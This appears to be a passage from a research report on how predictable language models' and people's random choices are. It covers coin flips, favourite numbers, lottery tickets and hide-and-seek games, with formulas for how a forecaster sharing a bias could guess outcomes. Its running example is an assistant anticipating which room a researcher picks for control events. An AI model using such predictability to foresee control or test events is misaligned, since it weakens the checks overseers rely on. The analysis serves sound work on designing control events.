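In another task, which gave their most useful result for the four meeting rooms, they had six models write 1,000 medical questions each, one per request, with four possible answers. They told the models to place the correct answer at random and equally often in positions A to D, and all six failed. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C 54.6% of the time and at A only 4.5% of the time. GPT-4o chose B 46.8% of the time and D 5.5%. A forecaster that always guessed C would have a hit rate of 55% against GPT-OSS-120B, so we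 would expect its surplus of hits over chance to reach two standard deviations after about nine control events.

The tests by Zhao and colleagues probably make the single responses look more random than they are. The tests checked how often each value occurred but not the order, so even values that repeated in a fixed order could pass.

Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ten separate lists of 20 numbers from 1 to 5. Across all 200 numbers, each of the five appeared exactly 40 times. The order was virtually identical in every list, so anyone who had seen one list could have predicted the other nine.

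### Coin flips and repeated numbers

Van Koevering and Kleinberg did the best study of the order of outcomes within a response, asking six models to flip 20 coins. The models are old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a small Qwen), so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

More than 94% of the models' coin-flip sequences began with heads. The models also switched between heads and tails too often. A real coin switches 3.5 times in eight flips on average, but most of the models switched about five times, even at higher temperatures. At a temperature of zero, GPT-4 often just alternated. The models switched so often that long runs were rare, and three heads in a row hardly ever occurred. GPT-3.5 was the exception, and occasionally produced runs of five or more.

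Van Koevering and Kleinberg then tried to predict the eighth flip from the previous seven, as Kleinberg's earlier study had done with people. They used a regression that could draw on the individual flips, the number of switches and the lengths of the runs. The squared error is 0.25 for a fair coin and was about 0.24 for people. It was lower for most models than for people, so those models' flips were easier to predict. At a temperature of 1, the error for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was 0.149. Predictions with that error could be right up to about 82% of the time, by the same arithmetic that gave a limit of about 58% for people.

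Some models were exceptions. Llama 3.1, at the same size and temperature, had an error of 0.248, which makes it harder to predict than people. GPT-3.5 was about as hard to predict as people at high temperatures. A newer version of a model can therefore be quite a bit more or less predictable than the last one.

Several simple explanations for the excessive switching turned out to be wrong, or at least insufficient:

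- The models might be reciting memorised sequences. Van Koevering and Kleinberg gave five models the first four or ten flips of sequences that the models had generated earlier and asked them to continue. The new flips matched the old ones only about half the time, as guesses would. Llama 3 did have one fixed habit, though: it began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads.
- The training text might contain many such sequences. A search of 500,000 web documents and 500,000 Wikipedia documents found no sequence of ten or more flips, and a statistics forum had only 13. Where strings of H and T did occur in large text collections, H usually followed H, the opposite of what the models do.
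- Some models can write two flips as one token, such as "HT". When the researchers blocked these tokens in Llama 3.1, its switching rate barely changed.
- The words "coin flip" might trigger the habit. But the models also switched too often when the task was a random walk, a string of bits or the odd and even rolls of a die. Llama 3.1 switched most, 80% of the time, when it had to assign patients to treatment or control.

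The search of the training text is the weakest of these tests because the million documents it covered are a tiny part of a model's training text. Still, the tests together suggest that the models have learned a general notion of what a random sequence looks like and generate sequences to fit it. The case of the patients is worrying in itself because a researcher might well ask a model to do the same thing.

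The same notion leads models to avoid repetition when they generate numbers. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) studied the base version of Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions, each at 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for one integer from 0 to 10, the tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's tuned version gave it most of the time. The base models favoured 7 only slightly.

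When West and Potts asked for ten integers in one response, most of this preference disappeared, and every model used the numbers more evenly. But the tuned models did this by rarely repeating a number. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers most often contain three repeats, as did the base models' sequences. For all the tuned models, the most common number of repeats was zero, which occurs in only about one in 650 fair sequences.

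A forecaster can use this by ruling out every number that has already appeared. If the model never repeats itself, the tenth number must be one of the two left, so a guess will be right half the time. Guessing among the unused numbers gives an average hit rate of 20% over the whole sequence, compared with 9% by chance.

The 70-billion-parameter model's choices of single integers were further from uniform than the 8-billion-parameter model's in every version, including the base version.

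### Language, wording and format

The same model can be almost fair in one setting and nearly deterministic in another. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested seven models from 2025 and 2026, with reasoning switched off and 50 answers to each request. GPT-5.1 gave 84% heads in English and 54% in Chinese, which is well within the range of a fair coin over 50 flips, but in French and Spanish one side came up at least 96% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave tails in English, Chinese and Spanish, and mostly heads in French. Kimi K2.5 spread its choices reasonably well when asked in English for an integer from −10 to 10, but gave the same integer every time in Chinese.

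*Deterministic or probabilistic?* (Coronado-Blázquez, 2025) had already found large differences between languages, using 75,600 requests in seven languages to older and mostly smaller models.

Changing the labels doesn't predictably reduce the bias. When the multimodal study replaced the options A to D with shapes, Greek letters or random codes, the models favoured particular new labels, often more strongly than before. Spacing can also matter. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's tests, Llama 3 switched between heads and tails 65% of the time when it put spaces between the letters and 38% when it ran them together, whereas a fair coin would switch 50% of the time.

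Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept giving the same four-digit PIN, but PINs still produced the most encouraging result: most of the other models in the multimodal study scored above 0.87 on a scale where 1 means uniform, and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.99. The study concludes that having many options can partly prevent a model from repeating a favourite answer.

Fifty answers are too few to support that conclusion. With 10,000 possible PINs, 50 answers could score no more than 0.42 by the study's own formula, so the published scores must use a different scale, most likely one on which 50 different PINs count as perfect. A high score on that scale shows that a model rarely repeated a PIN. A source that picked at random from only 1,000 of the PINs would still produce 50 different ones 29% of the time. The models may be quite good at making up PINs, but nobody has shown that their choices are close to uniform.

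A study of lottery numbers shows that language models' choices can depart from chance even when the range of options is huge. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49. Each system received 200 requests, divided among four wordings, and together they returned 1,184 valid tickets. The systems were all in service in September 2026 and are the most recent in the studies described here, but they did not include the strongest models then available.

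There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so a set of 200 fair draws would contain a repeat only about one time in 700. GPT-5.6 Luna produced eight different tickets in 200 answers, and 101 of the answers were the same ticket. The most common ticket made up 22.5% of the answers from Grok 4.5, the most varied system, and 68% of those from Perplexity's Sonar. A forecaster that always guessed Sonar's most common ticket would get all six numbers right about two times in three.

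Żatuchin did not check whether the companies reused stored answers to repeated requests, which would also produce identical tickets. That can't be the whole explanation, because Grok 4.5 returned 36 different tickets in response to 50 identical requests. The cause matters little to a researcher who uses such a service to generate outcomes, because stored answers are as predictable as a model's most frequent answers.

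The effect of the wording depended on the system. With Claude Sonnet 5, the most common ticket for each wording made up between 26% and 36% of the answers. Grok 4.5 was far more sensitive. Its most common ticket made up 8% of its answers when the request was for "six different random numbers" and 72% when it was for "six lottery numbers". A researcher who tested the first wording and then used the second would have badly underestimated how predictable the outcomes were.

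## How much can a forecaster gain from a shared bias?

If the person or model choosing the outcomes favours one room, this helps a forecaster only if the forecaster favours the same room. The size of the gain depends on how strongly each favours it.

Suppose the outcome maker picks option $i$ with probability $p_i$ and the forecaster guesses it with probability $q_i$, and neither sees the other's choice. Both land on option $i$ with probability $p_iq_i$, so the hit rate is

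$$H=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_iq_i.$$

To compare this with the chance level, write each probability as $1/k$ plus a lean towards or away from that option. The leans on each side add up to zero, so the cross terms vanish and leave

$$H=\frac1k+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(p_i-\frac1k\right)\left(q_i-\frac1k\right).$$

A term in the second sum is positive when both sides favour an option or both avoid it.

When outcomes are chosen uniformly, every first bracket is zero, which is why the assistant's habits dropped out of the earlier sum. A forecaster that guesses uniformly also scores $1/k$, however lopsided the outcomes are. This is less useful to a researcher, who can change how the outcomes are made but usually can't make the forecaster's guesses uniform.

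If the two sides have opposite biases, the hit rate falls below chance. In the extreme case, the visitor always goes to room 3 and the assistant never prepares it, so the hit rate is zero.

The best possible forecaster always guesses the outcome maker's most likely option and scores the largest $p_i$. A forecaster that only shares the bias does less well. For the model that chose the four rooms with probabilities of 3%, 25%, 68% and 3%, always guessing room 3 would be right 68% of the time. An identical copy, drawing its guesses from the same probabilities, would be right 53% of the time, well above the 25% expected from uniform guessing, without knowing anything about the model it is guessing.

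### Hiding a prize in one of four boxes

Rubinstein, Tversky and Heller (1997), in *Naive Strategies in Competitive Games*, tested people in a game where a shared bias cost one side money. One player, the hider, put a prize in one of four boxes in a row. The other, the seeker, could open one box. In the best-known version, the boxes were labelled A, B, A, A, and both players knew the labels and their order.

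A hider who picks each box with a probability of 25% holds the seeker to 25%, whatever the seeker does. The 53 hiders and 62 seekers did something else, according to the figures that Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Fatal Attraction*, reprint:

| Box | Hiders | Seekers | Added to the hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, left end | 9% | 13% | 1.9 points |
| B | 36% | 31% | 0.7 points |
| A, central | 40% | 45% | 3.0 points |
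| A, right end | 15% | 11% | 1.4 points |

The last column multiplies the two leans, so the left end gives $(-0.16)\times(-0.12)=0.019$. Together the four boxes add 7 points, so a seeker could expect to find the prize 32% of the time. Nearly half of that gain comes from the two end boxes, which both hiders and seekers avoided.

The hiders had money at stake and knew that someone would come looking, but they still hid where seekers tended to look. A researcher who picks a room for a control event has no such reason to avoid a predictable choice.

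However, 32% is at the high end. Crawford and Iriberri analysed six versions of the game, and the same formula gives hit rates from 27% to 32%, or 28% when all 1,184 choices are pooled. One version labelled the boxes 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is about the closest this research comes to the four meeting rooms. Box 3 drew 36% of the hiders and 48% of the seekers, and the overall hit rate was 29%. *The lottery player's fallacy* (Wolff, 2021) assembled a larger set of choices for the A, B, A, A boxes, mostly from later experiments. With 339 hiders and 281 seekers, that set also gives a hit rate of 29%.

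In two of the six versions, the box held a mine, so the seeker wanted to avoid it. Seekers still picked it about 27% of the time.

Sometimes the leans oppose each other. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, ran the game with 36 sets of boxes, each with one odd box out (for example "love" beside "hate", "detest" and "dislike"), and shuffled the positions for each pair of players. With four boxes, hiders chose the odd one 15% of the time and seekers 27.5%. If both spread their other choices evenly, the hit rate is

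$$0.15\times0.275+3\times\frac{0.85}{3}\times\frac{0.725}{3}=24.7\%,$$

just under chance. With eight boxes, the same calculation gives 11.9% against 12.5%. Even in their games most like A, B, A, A, the hit rate comes to only about 24%, assuming that the two end boxes were equally popular. That rests on 185 choices per side, many by the same people, so it doesn't overturn the larger samples. But it does show that a shared bias among people depends on details of the set-up, and a researcher can't count on its size or even its direction.

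### Why did the hiders make it easy?

Both hiders and seekers avoided the ends. Rubinstein and his co-authors thought the players were naive, and that the hiders either did not expect the seekers to avoid the ends or did not realize that this made the ends safer places to hide.

Crawford and Iriberri doubted that people would be so unstrategic in such a simple game. They also pointed out that naive avoidance doesn't explain why seekers chose the central A even more often than hiders did. They proposed level-$k$ reasoning instead. A level-0 player ignores the opponent and chooses whatever stands out, here the B or the ends. A level-1 player assumes the opponent is at level 0 and makes the best reply, a level-2 player does the same against level 1, and so on.

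Level-1 hiders therefore choose the central A, where a level-0 seeker is least likely to look. Level-2 seekers expect this and open the central A. Level-3 hiders expect that and hide elsewhere. Crawford and Iriberri estimated that 19% of players are at level 1, 32% at level 2, 24% at level 3 and 25% at level 4. No players are at level 0; the others only imagine such players. With this mixture, 35% of hiders and 44% of seekers would choose the central A, which is close to the pooled data.

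Hargreaves Heap and colleagues objected that a model this flexible could have fitted many results. They counted 18 possible patterns of choices, and plausible versions of the model could produce seven of them. They also tested the model on other games with the same boxes. When two players both win by choosing the same box, most choose the odd one, so level-0 players ought to favour it. If so, the odd box should attract at least 31% of choices, averaged over hiders, seekers and pairs who both win by choosing different boxes, but it attracted 22%.

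Crawford (2018), in *“Fatal Attraction” and Level-k Thinking in Games with Non-neutral Frames*, replied that even naive players can tell a game of matching from a game of hiding, so their choices in one needn't reveal their starting point in the other. This defence is fair, but it means the theory can predict little about a new game until someone has decided what level-0 players do in it.

Wolff's explanation is simpler. Once people see no reason to prefer any box, they stop thinking about the opponent and choose as if placing a bet. To test this, Wolff asked 140 people to bet on a box, with a die roll deciding which box won, so they had no opponent and every box was equally good. On boxes labelled A, B, A, A, their bets split 13%, 33%, 41% and 13%. Across eight sets of labels, the box most popular with bettors was nearly always the most popular with hiders and with seekers too. A model that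 mixed such bets with uniform choices predicted behaviour in new games better than the level-$k$ models did, although some level-$k$ models fitted the hide-and-seek data more closely after the fact.

The dispute matters because a control event has no opponent. If the seekers' advantage came from players trying to outthink each other, it might disappear when a researcher just picks a room and an assistant prepares one. Wolff's bets suggest that it would not. Two people who chose like the bettors would match 31% of the time when the options were labelled A, B, A, A, and 27% of the time when they were labelled 1, 2, 3, 4.

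### A guesser that nearly always says 7

The gain can be much larger with digits. GPT-4o answered 7 in 97% of the requests for a number from 1 to 10 that Jang and colleagues made, and 28.4% of the people in the pooled surveys that Ansari reports chose 7. If the model guesses the people's numbers, its hit rate is at least

$$0.97\times0.284=27.5\%,$$

against a chance level of 10%. The other 3% of its guesses can add a little, but the total can't exceed 28.4%, because no digit is more popular than 7.

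The two figures come from slightly different ranges, since the people chose from 0 to 9. The hit rate would be about 32% against YouGov's British respondents, who did choose from 1 to 10.

The formula gives the same result if the two sides swap places, so people guessing GPT-4o's outcomes also score at least 27.5% on average. But while no guesser can beat 28.4% on outcomes chosen by people, anyone who has noticed GPT-4o's habit can score 97% on its outcomes.

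### Biases that depend on the situation

So far each side has had one fixed set of odds. In practice the odds may change with the weather, the wording of a message or the previous outcome. Call whatever both sides can respond to the context, $c$, and write $p_i(c)$ and $q_i(c)$ for the odds in that context. If the two sides choose independently once the context is given, then

$$H=\frac1k+\operatorname{E}_c\left[\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(p_i(c)-\frac1k\right)\left(q_i(c)-\frac1k\right)\right],$$

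where $\operatorname{E}_c$ is the average over contexts, weighted by how often each occurs. It can help to split this into two parts:

$$H=\sum_i\bar p_i\,\bar q_i+\sum_i\operatorname{Cov}_c\big(p_i(c),q_i(c)\big).$$

The bars mark overall averages. If either side is uniform overall, the first part is $1/k$. The second part, the covariance, measures whether the two sides' odds rise and fall together. It can be large even when both sides are uniform overall.

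Suppose rooms 1 and 2 face the sun and half of all mornings are frosty. On frosty mornings the researcher picks rooms 1 and 2 with a probability of 40% each and rooms 3 and 4 with 10% each. On mild mornings it is the other way round. Over the year each room comes up a quarter of the time. If the assistant has the same habit, its hit rate is

$$2\times0.4^2+2\times0.1^2=34\%.$$

With the opposite habit the assistant would score 16%.

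The most common context is probably the previous outcome. An assistant that tidies up after each visitor knows yesterday's room, and a coin guesser usually sees how the last flip landed. Suppose someone makes up a series of coin flips and switches sides 60% of the time, roughly the rate that Rapoport and Budescu observed. Heads and tails still come up equally often. *Human Inferences about Sequences* notes that a two-sided series is least predictable when it switches exactly half the time, so this series is partly predictable from the previous flip.

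If the outcome maker switches at rate $a$ and the forecaster predicts a switch at rate $b$, the hit rate is

$$H=\tfrac12+2\left(a-\tfrac12\right)\left(b-\tfrac12\right).$$

If the outcome maker switches on 60% of flips, a forecaster that always predicts a switch is right 60% of the time. A forecaster that imitates the outcome maker by predicting a switch on 60% of flips is right 52% of the time.

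People seem to have this bias when they judge a series as well as when they write one. *The role of the working memory storage component* cites experiments in which people rated series with switching rates of 60 to 70% as more random than series that switched half the time. So a human forecaster guessing what follows a head may well say tails, and be right more often than chance.

These gains require the forecaster to see earlier flips. Without that feedback, its guesses may switch between heads and tails as often as the outcome maker's flips do, but they soon match the flips only about half the time. If both series begin with heads and switch 60% of the time, they match on 52% of second flips, and by the third flip the advantage over chance is under a tenth of a percentage point.

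With $k$ options the corresponding formula is

$$H=\frac1k+\frac{k}{k-1}\left(r-\frac1k\right)\left(s-\frac1k\right),$$

where $r$ is how often the outcome maker repeats the last outcome and $s$ is how often the forecaster guesses that it will. Both spread their remaining choices evenly. With four rooms and no repeats on either side, this gives the same 33% as deliberately ruling out yesterday's room, so here a forecaster that just shares the habit does as well as anyone could.

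### When the forecaster states probabilities

Some forecasters give a probability for every option instead of a single guess. A common way to score them is by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. A forecaster that always says $1/k$ is the natural baseline, and the average gain over it, in bits per event, is

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{k}p_i\log_2(kq_i).$$

A gain of one bit corresponds to giving the actual outcome twice the baseline probability. The formula also splits in two:

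$$G=D(p\,\|\,u)-D(p\,\|\,q),\qquad D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Here $u$ is the uniform distribution, and $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much expected score a forecaster loses by forecasting $q$ when the true probabilities are $p$. The best forecaster states $p$ and gains $D(p\,\|\,u)$ over the baseline. When outcomes are uniform, this maximum gain is zero, and any bias in the forecast lowers the expected score below the baseline. Bias does not lower a guesser's expected hit rate when outcomes are uniform.

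If we treat the seekers' choices on A, B, A, A as a forecast of the hiders' choices, the gain is 0.19 bits out of a possible 0.22. By hit rate, the seekers gained less than half of what was available, 7 percentage points out of 15, since always opening the central A would have scored 40%. They do better in bits because the logarithmic score depends on the whole distribution, which their choices nearly matched.

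The logarithmic score also penalizes overconfidence severely. Suppose a forecaster gives 7 a probability of 97% and divides the rest equally among the other nine digits. If people choose 7 with a probability of 28.4%, this forecaster loses 2.6 bits per event relative to the baseline, because it is almost certain of 7 and people usually choose another digit. A forecaster that gives 7 a probability of 28.4% gains 0.19 bits. If the first forecaster guessed digits according to its forecast, its hit rate would be well above the 10% expected by chance, even though its logarithmic score is worse than the baseline's.

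When outcomes depend on context, the researcher averages $G$ over the contexts. For example, a forecaster that correctly gives a 60% probability to a switch between heads and tails gains about 0.03 bits per flip.

### How many events reveal the bias?

A researcher who sees too many hits needs enough control events to tell a shared bias from luck. Suppose the researcher raises the alarm only when chance would produce that many hits at most 5% of the time, and wants the alarm to sound in 80% of the experiments where the bias is present. With a chance level of $p_0$ and a true hit rate of $p_1$, the number of events needed is about

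$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2.$$

This is stricter than waiting until the expected surplus reaches two standard deviations, when the actual surplus would still fall below that level about half the time.

| Outcomes and forecaster | Chance level | Hit rate | Events needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's digits, a guesser that says 7 in 97% of cases | 10% | 27.5% | about 25 |
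| Four rooms, both sides respond to frost in the same way | 25% | 34% | about 150 |
| Coin that switches 60% of the time, forecaster always predicts a switch | 50% | 60% | about 150 |
| Boxes A, B, A, A, original experiment | 25% | 32% | about 250 |
| Boxes A, B, A, A, Wolff's larger set | 25% | 28.8% | about 800 |
| Coin that switches 60% of the time, forecaster predicts a switch 60% of the time | 50% | 52% | about 3,900 |
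| Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' four boxes, opposed leans | 25% | 24.7% | about 100,000 |

The last row applies to a test for too few hits. The formula gives slightly low figures for small numbers, and an exact count raises the 25 in the first row to about 27. Halving the excess roughly quadruples the number of events needed, so weaker biases are much harder to detect.

Most of these numbers are larger than the 100 control days in the meeting-room example. With 100 days and a true hit rate of 32%, the number of hits would fall above a preset acceptable range of 17 to 33 only a little more than a third of the time.

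## Do models share these biases with people and with one another?

Suppose a researcher picks the visitor's room each morning and tends to pick room 3. An assistant could guess the room better than chance for any of three reasons. It may also favour room 3. It may have no such preference but have read that people tend to choose 3. Or it may have noticed that visitors went to room 3 on eleven of the last twenty days.

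A shared bias can help the assistant prepare the right room from the first day, but how much it helps is limited by how closely the assistant's bias matches the chooser's. Knowing of the bias also helps from the first day, because the assistant can prepare the most likely room every time. Learning the pattern requires a record of earlier outcomes, so hiding those outcomes prevents it.

Most of the evidence concerns shared bias, and it is strongest for a model paired with itself.

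### A model paired with itself

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 language models and 301 Americans to name a city, a colour, a positive number and nine other things. One version of the task gave no reason to match anyone or to avoid matching. The researchers calculated how often two independent answers agreed, which is the hit rate when one answer is used as a guess at the other.

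Two runs of the same model agreed 58% of the time on average, compared with 14% for two people. The models' rates ranged from 27% for a small DeepSeek model to 92% for Google's Gemma 3 27B. Across 50 runs, Gemma gave an average of 1.4 different answers to each question, while 50 people gave about 32.

In another version, the models were told to give a different answer from another language model. Two runs of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. For Gemma the figure was 93%, so the instruction had no useful effect.

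A request for "a city" is not a request for a random city. In a further test, Ballestero and colleagues told each model to list 100 valid answers (or all of them, for letters and months) and then choose one uniformly at random. Agreement between runs of the same model fell to 12%. Fair draws from identical lists would agree about 2% of the time, so a copy of the model would still have matched its choice about six times as often as expected by chance.

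West and Potts tested predictability more directly with a game of hide-and-seek. In each round, a model chose one of seven hiding places, and a program that could read the model's probabilities for each place searched the likeliest. A random search would succeed in 14.3% of rounds. The program found the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 in 47% to 78% of rounds and the two base versions in 24.5% and 33%.

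These figures are a ceiling, because no real forecaster can read the outcome maker's probabilities. An ordinary second model would do less well. For an exact copy that draws its guess from the same probabilities, we can work out how much less. If the likeliest place has probability $M$, the copy's hit rate $H$ satisfies

$$M^2+\frac{(1-M)^2}{6}\le H\le M.$$

The lower limit applies when the other six places are equally likely, and averaging over rounds with different values of $M$ can only raise it. The copy would be right at least 61% of the time for the most predictable tuned version and at least 27% of the time for the least predictable. The lower limits for the base versions are 18% and 16%, barely above chance.

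West and Potts also had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program with the same access. The program predicted 48% to 67% of the tuned versions' moves and just under half of the base versions', compared with 33% by chance. The tuned versions put more of their probability on a single move after a win or a draw than after a loss, so a forecaster can use the last result to judge how confident to be about the next move.

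### People and models

Ballestero and colleagues published the five most common answers from people and from models, but did not calculate how often a model's answer matched a person's. Multiplying the two groups' shares for each answer and adding the products gives a match rate of about 15%, averaged over the twelve questions. Less common answers would raise it slightly. A model would therefore guess a person's answer about as well as another person would.

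People and models share favourites in some categories but not others. Both name blue and roses most often, and the match rate for colours and flowers is about 35%. But when asked for a disease, people most often name cancer and models diabetes, and the match rate is only about 3%. For a positive number with no upper limit, people most often say 2 and models 7. The models give the shared favourites often enough to make up for these mismatches.

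Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found less similarity. They tested more than 20 models on 28 multiple-choice questions that an earlier study had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They used three different instructions. "Pick" means choosing an option without regard to anyone else. "Guess" means guessing what a partner chooses. "Coordinate" means that both partners earn points only if they choose the same option.

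They measured agreement with a coordination index. If $m_j$ of $n$ answers chose option $j$, the index is

$$\text{CI}=\sum_j\frac{m_j(m_j-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

which is the probability that two answers drawn from the pile are the same. For a large pile it is close to $\sum_j p_j^2$, the hit rate when outcome maker and forecaster choose with the same odds. Aharon and colleagues multiplied it by the number of options, so that 1 means chance and, with five options, 5 means that everyone agrees. These are the averages for people and for two families of models:

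| Questions and instruction | People | Llama (three models) | Qwen (two models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

"Pick" is closest to a researcher choosing a room. With five options, an index of 2.21 corresponds to a hit rate of 44%, while 1.20 corresponds to 24%, not much above the 20% expected by chance. The "guess" rows show how often guessers agreed with one another, not how often they matched a partner's pick.

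The index in the table also compares people only with people and models only with models. To see what happens when they meet, Aharon and colleagues mixed people's answers with those of GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For the Nottingham questions with the "coordinate" instruction, the index dropped by 0.87, to about 1.31. If the mixture was half and half, then half of all pairs consisted of a person and the model, a quarter of two people and a quarter of two model answers. Even if the model's answers agreed with one another only at the chance rate, the mixed pairs would have an index of

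$$\frac{1.31-0.25\times2.18-0.25\times1}{0.5}\approx1.03.$$

The model almost certainly agreed with itself more often than that, which would put the mixed pairs below chance.

People and models chose differently on several questions that asked them to coordinate on an answer. When the options were five times of the week, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while most models split between two answers. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people chose Florida, and the models tended to choose whichever option came first. Among the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list.

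The two studies probably disagree because their questions differed. Roses and pizza are famous everywhere, whereas the best answer in Nottingham often depended on what people there enjoy. Aharon and colleagues also shuffled the options, so a habit of picking the first one didn't help models agree with anyone. That habit would help if both sides saw the options in the same order, as they would with numbered rooms.

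People and models have similar biases when choosing small numbers. Ansari found that 7 was the most common choice from 1 to 10 in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models, with most models tested twice, once in each of two prompt formats. People also choose 7 most often from 0 to 9. There is little to compare for larger ranges. Popular accounts say people choose 17 most often from 1 to 20, but it was the most common choice in only two of the 33 tests at that range.

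### Knowing what the other side will choose

Language models have probably been trained on a good deal of text about people's favourite numbers, but the evidence that they can use this kind of knowledge is indirect.

Some of it comes from the Saturday night question. When Aharon and colleagues told the models that they and their partner were in Nottingham, and that they should choose as a local would, nearly all of them chose Saturday night. The index rose above 4.6 out of 5 for all three instructions. So the models had the relevant information but did not use it until the prompt called for it. The same prompt did not help with Florida.

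Jang and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-4o. They took 100 opinion questions from American surveys and had the model answer each one as 100 imagined respondents. The total variation distance between its answers and the real ones was 0.46. When they instead asked the model what share of people would give each answer, the distance was 0.22. A forecaster that states probabilities might therefore predict human-chosen outcomes well even if its own picks don't resemble a person's. But this result may not extend to arbitrary choices, because people have written far more about their opinions than about which room they would pick.

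Models can also work out what another player is likely to find obvious. When Ballestero and colleagues' task rewarded matching answers, models chose the number 1 in 79% of answers, up from 6%, and the letter E in 50%, up from 8%. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests built from games, includes a similar case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to match a partner's choice without communicating. The model reasoned that people often settle on the first or default option, and chose "Alpha" because it came first.

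This skill could easily backfire in a control event, where the outcome maker isn't trying to match anyone. When the models were asked for a positive number in the version without rewards, two of their pooled answers would match about 26% of the time. If the forecaster instead answers as it would to coordinate, usually saying 1, it would match one of those answers at most 12% of the time. Reasoning about the other side helps only if the forecaster is right about what the other side is doing.

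It is also unclear how far models adapt to the kind of partner they have. Ballestero and colleagues ran the task twice more with each model, telling it once that it was paired with a person and once with a copy of itself. This changed what the models wrote about the partner, but on average it had no significant effect on how often two runs of the same model agreed. The models could still have adapted somewhat, because their answers could change without changing that rate.

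### Learning from earlier outcomes

An assistant that sees where each visitor goes could learn the outcome maker's habits during the test. Two studies show that a model's choices contain plenty of learnable patterns, although both used trained programs to learn them.

In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) asked 25 open-weight models for random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". They ran the models in 237 configurations, which differed in temperature, standing instructions or how far the weights had been compressed. Given 32 new sequences from one configuration, a program that had seen labelled sequences from every configuration identified the right one 77% of the time, compared with 0.4% for guessing.

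The models' probabilities explain why this works. For most pairs of symbols, the two options were within a factor of two of each other at fewer than a quarter of the steps. In the remaining steps the likelier symbol had a probability of at least two thirds. A forecaster with access to those probabilities would be right at least

$$\tfrac34\times\tfrac23+\tfrac14\times\tfrac12=62.5\%$$

of the time, compared with 50% for a fair coin. The exception was 0 and 1, for which the sequences were noticeably more random, perhaps because such strings are common in training text.

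In *One Sequence Is Enough*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked 51 models to write 294 integers between 1 and 355, going by instinct and avoiding counting or repeating blocks. Their program correctly identified the model 92.7% of the time from one response and 97.1% of the time from four. Always guessing the model with the most responses in their data would have been right about 13% of the time.

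A forecaster that had identified the outcome maker in this way could run its own copy of the model to predict later outcomes. But Meng and colleagues trained their program on about 3,500 labelled sequences, while an assistant might see twenty or thirty rooms. Recognising which model produced a sequence is also easier than predicting its next number, as it was with people. The studies are good evidence that models have stable habits, but little evidence of how quickly an ordinary forecaster would learn them.

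These results also count against the idea that all models have the same bias, since nobody could tell the models apart if their sequences followed identical patterns. The differences may be small, though. Two models can both choose the same number most often and still differ enough elsewhere for a program to distinguish them.

### Different models and close relatives

Ballestero and colleagues found that answers from different models agreed 37% of the time on average, compared with 58% for two runs of the same model and 14% for two people. When the models had to choose at random from their own lists, different models agreed 4% of the time, about twice the rate for fair draws from a common list. These models date from 2025 or earlier and have all been superseded.

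Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family agreed more than a mixed group did. They say that people did better than single families on the Nottingham questions, both when guessing and when coordinating, but their averages, shown above, put Llama slightly ahead on both. The finding about families doesn't depend on that comparison.

Tuned models usually share a favourite number when the range is small, but they agree much less when it is larger. In Ansari's tests, 3 was the favourite from 1 to 5 in 91% of cases, and 7 was the favourite from 1 to 10 in 85%. For wider ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of cases. The five newer models that Jang and colleagues tested each had a different favourite from 1 to 100 (73, 47, 53, 42 and 1).

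This is evidence against a universal bias, but it is little help to someone designing a control event, because most control events have only a few options, and models agree most when options are few. Choosing among four rooms, for example, is much more like picking a number from 1 to 5 than from 1 to 100.

With more options, the hit rate depends almost entirely on the pair. The published probabilities and counts allow a rough calculation for some of them:

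| Outcome maker and forecaster | Range | Chance level | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and a copy of itself | 1 to 30 | 3.3% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B | 1 to 30 | 3.3% | 98% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 1 to 30 | 3.3% | 94% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash | 1 to 100 | 1% | at least 70% |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-1.7B | 1 to 30 | 3.3% | at most 2% |
| Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 1B | 1 to 30 | 3.3% | under 0.1% |

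The first three rows and the last two use Ansari's probabilities for tuned models whose reply began with "Answer:". They show that a model's family doesn't reliably predict which number it picks. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B come from different companies, but both almost always say 17. The smaller Gemma 3 1B almost always says 15, so it hardly ever matches Gemma 3 4B. Successive versions can differ too. GPT-4o favours 42, while GPT-5.4 favours 73.

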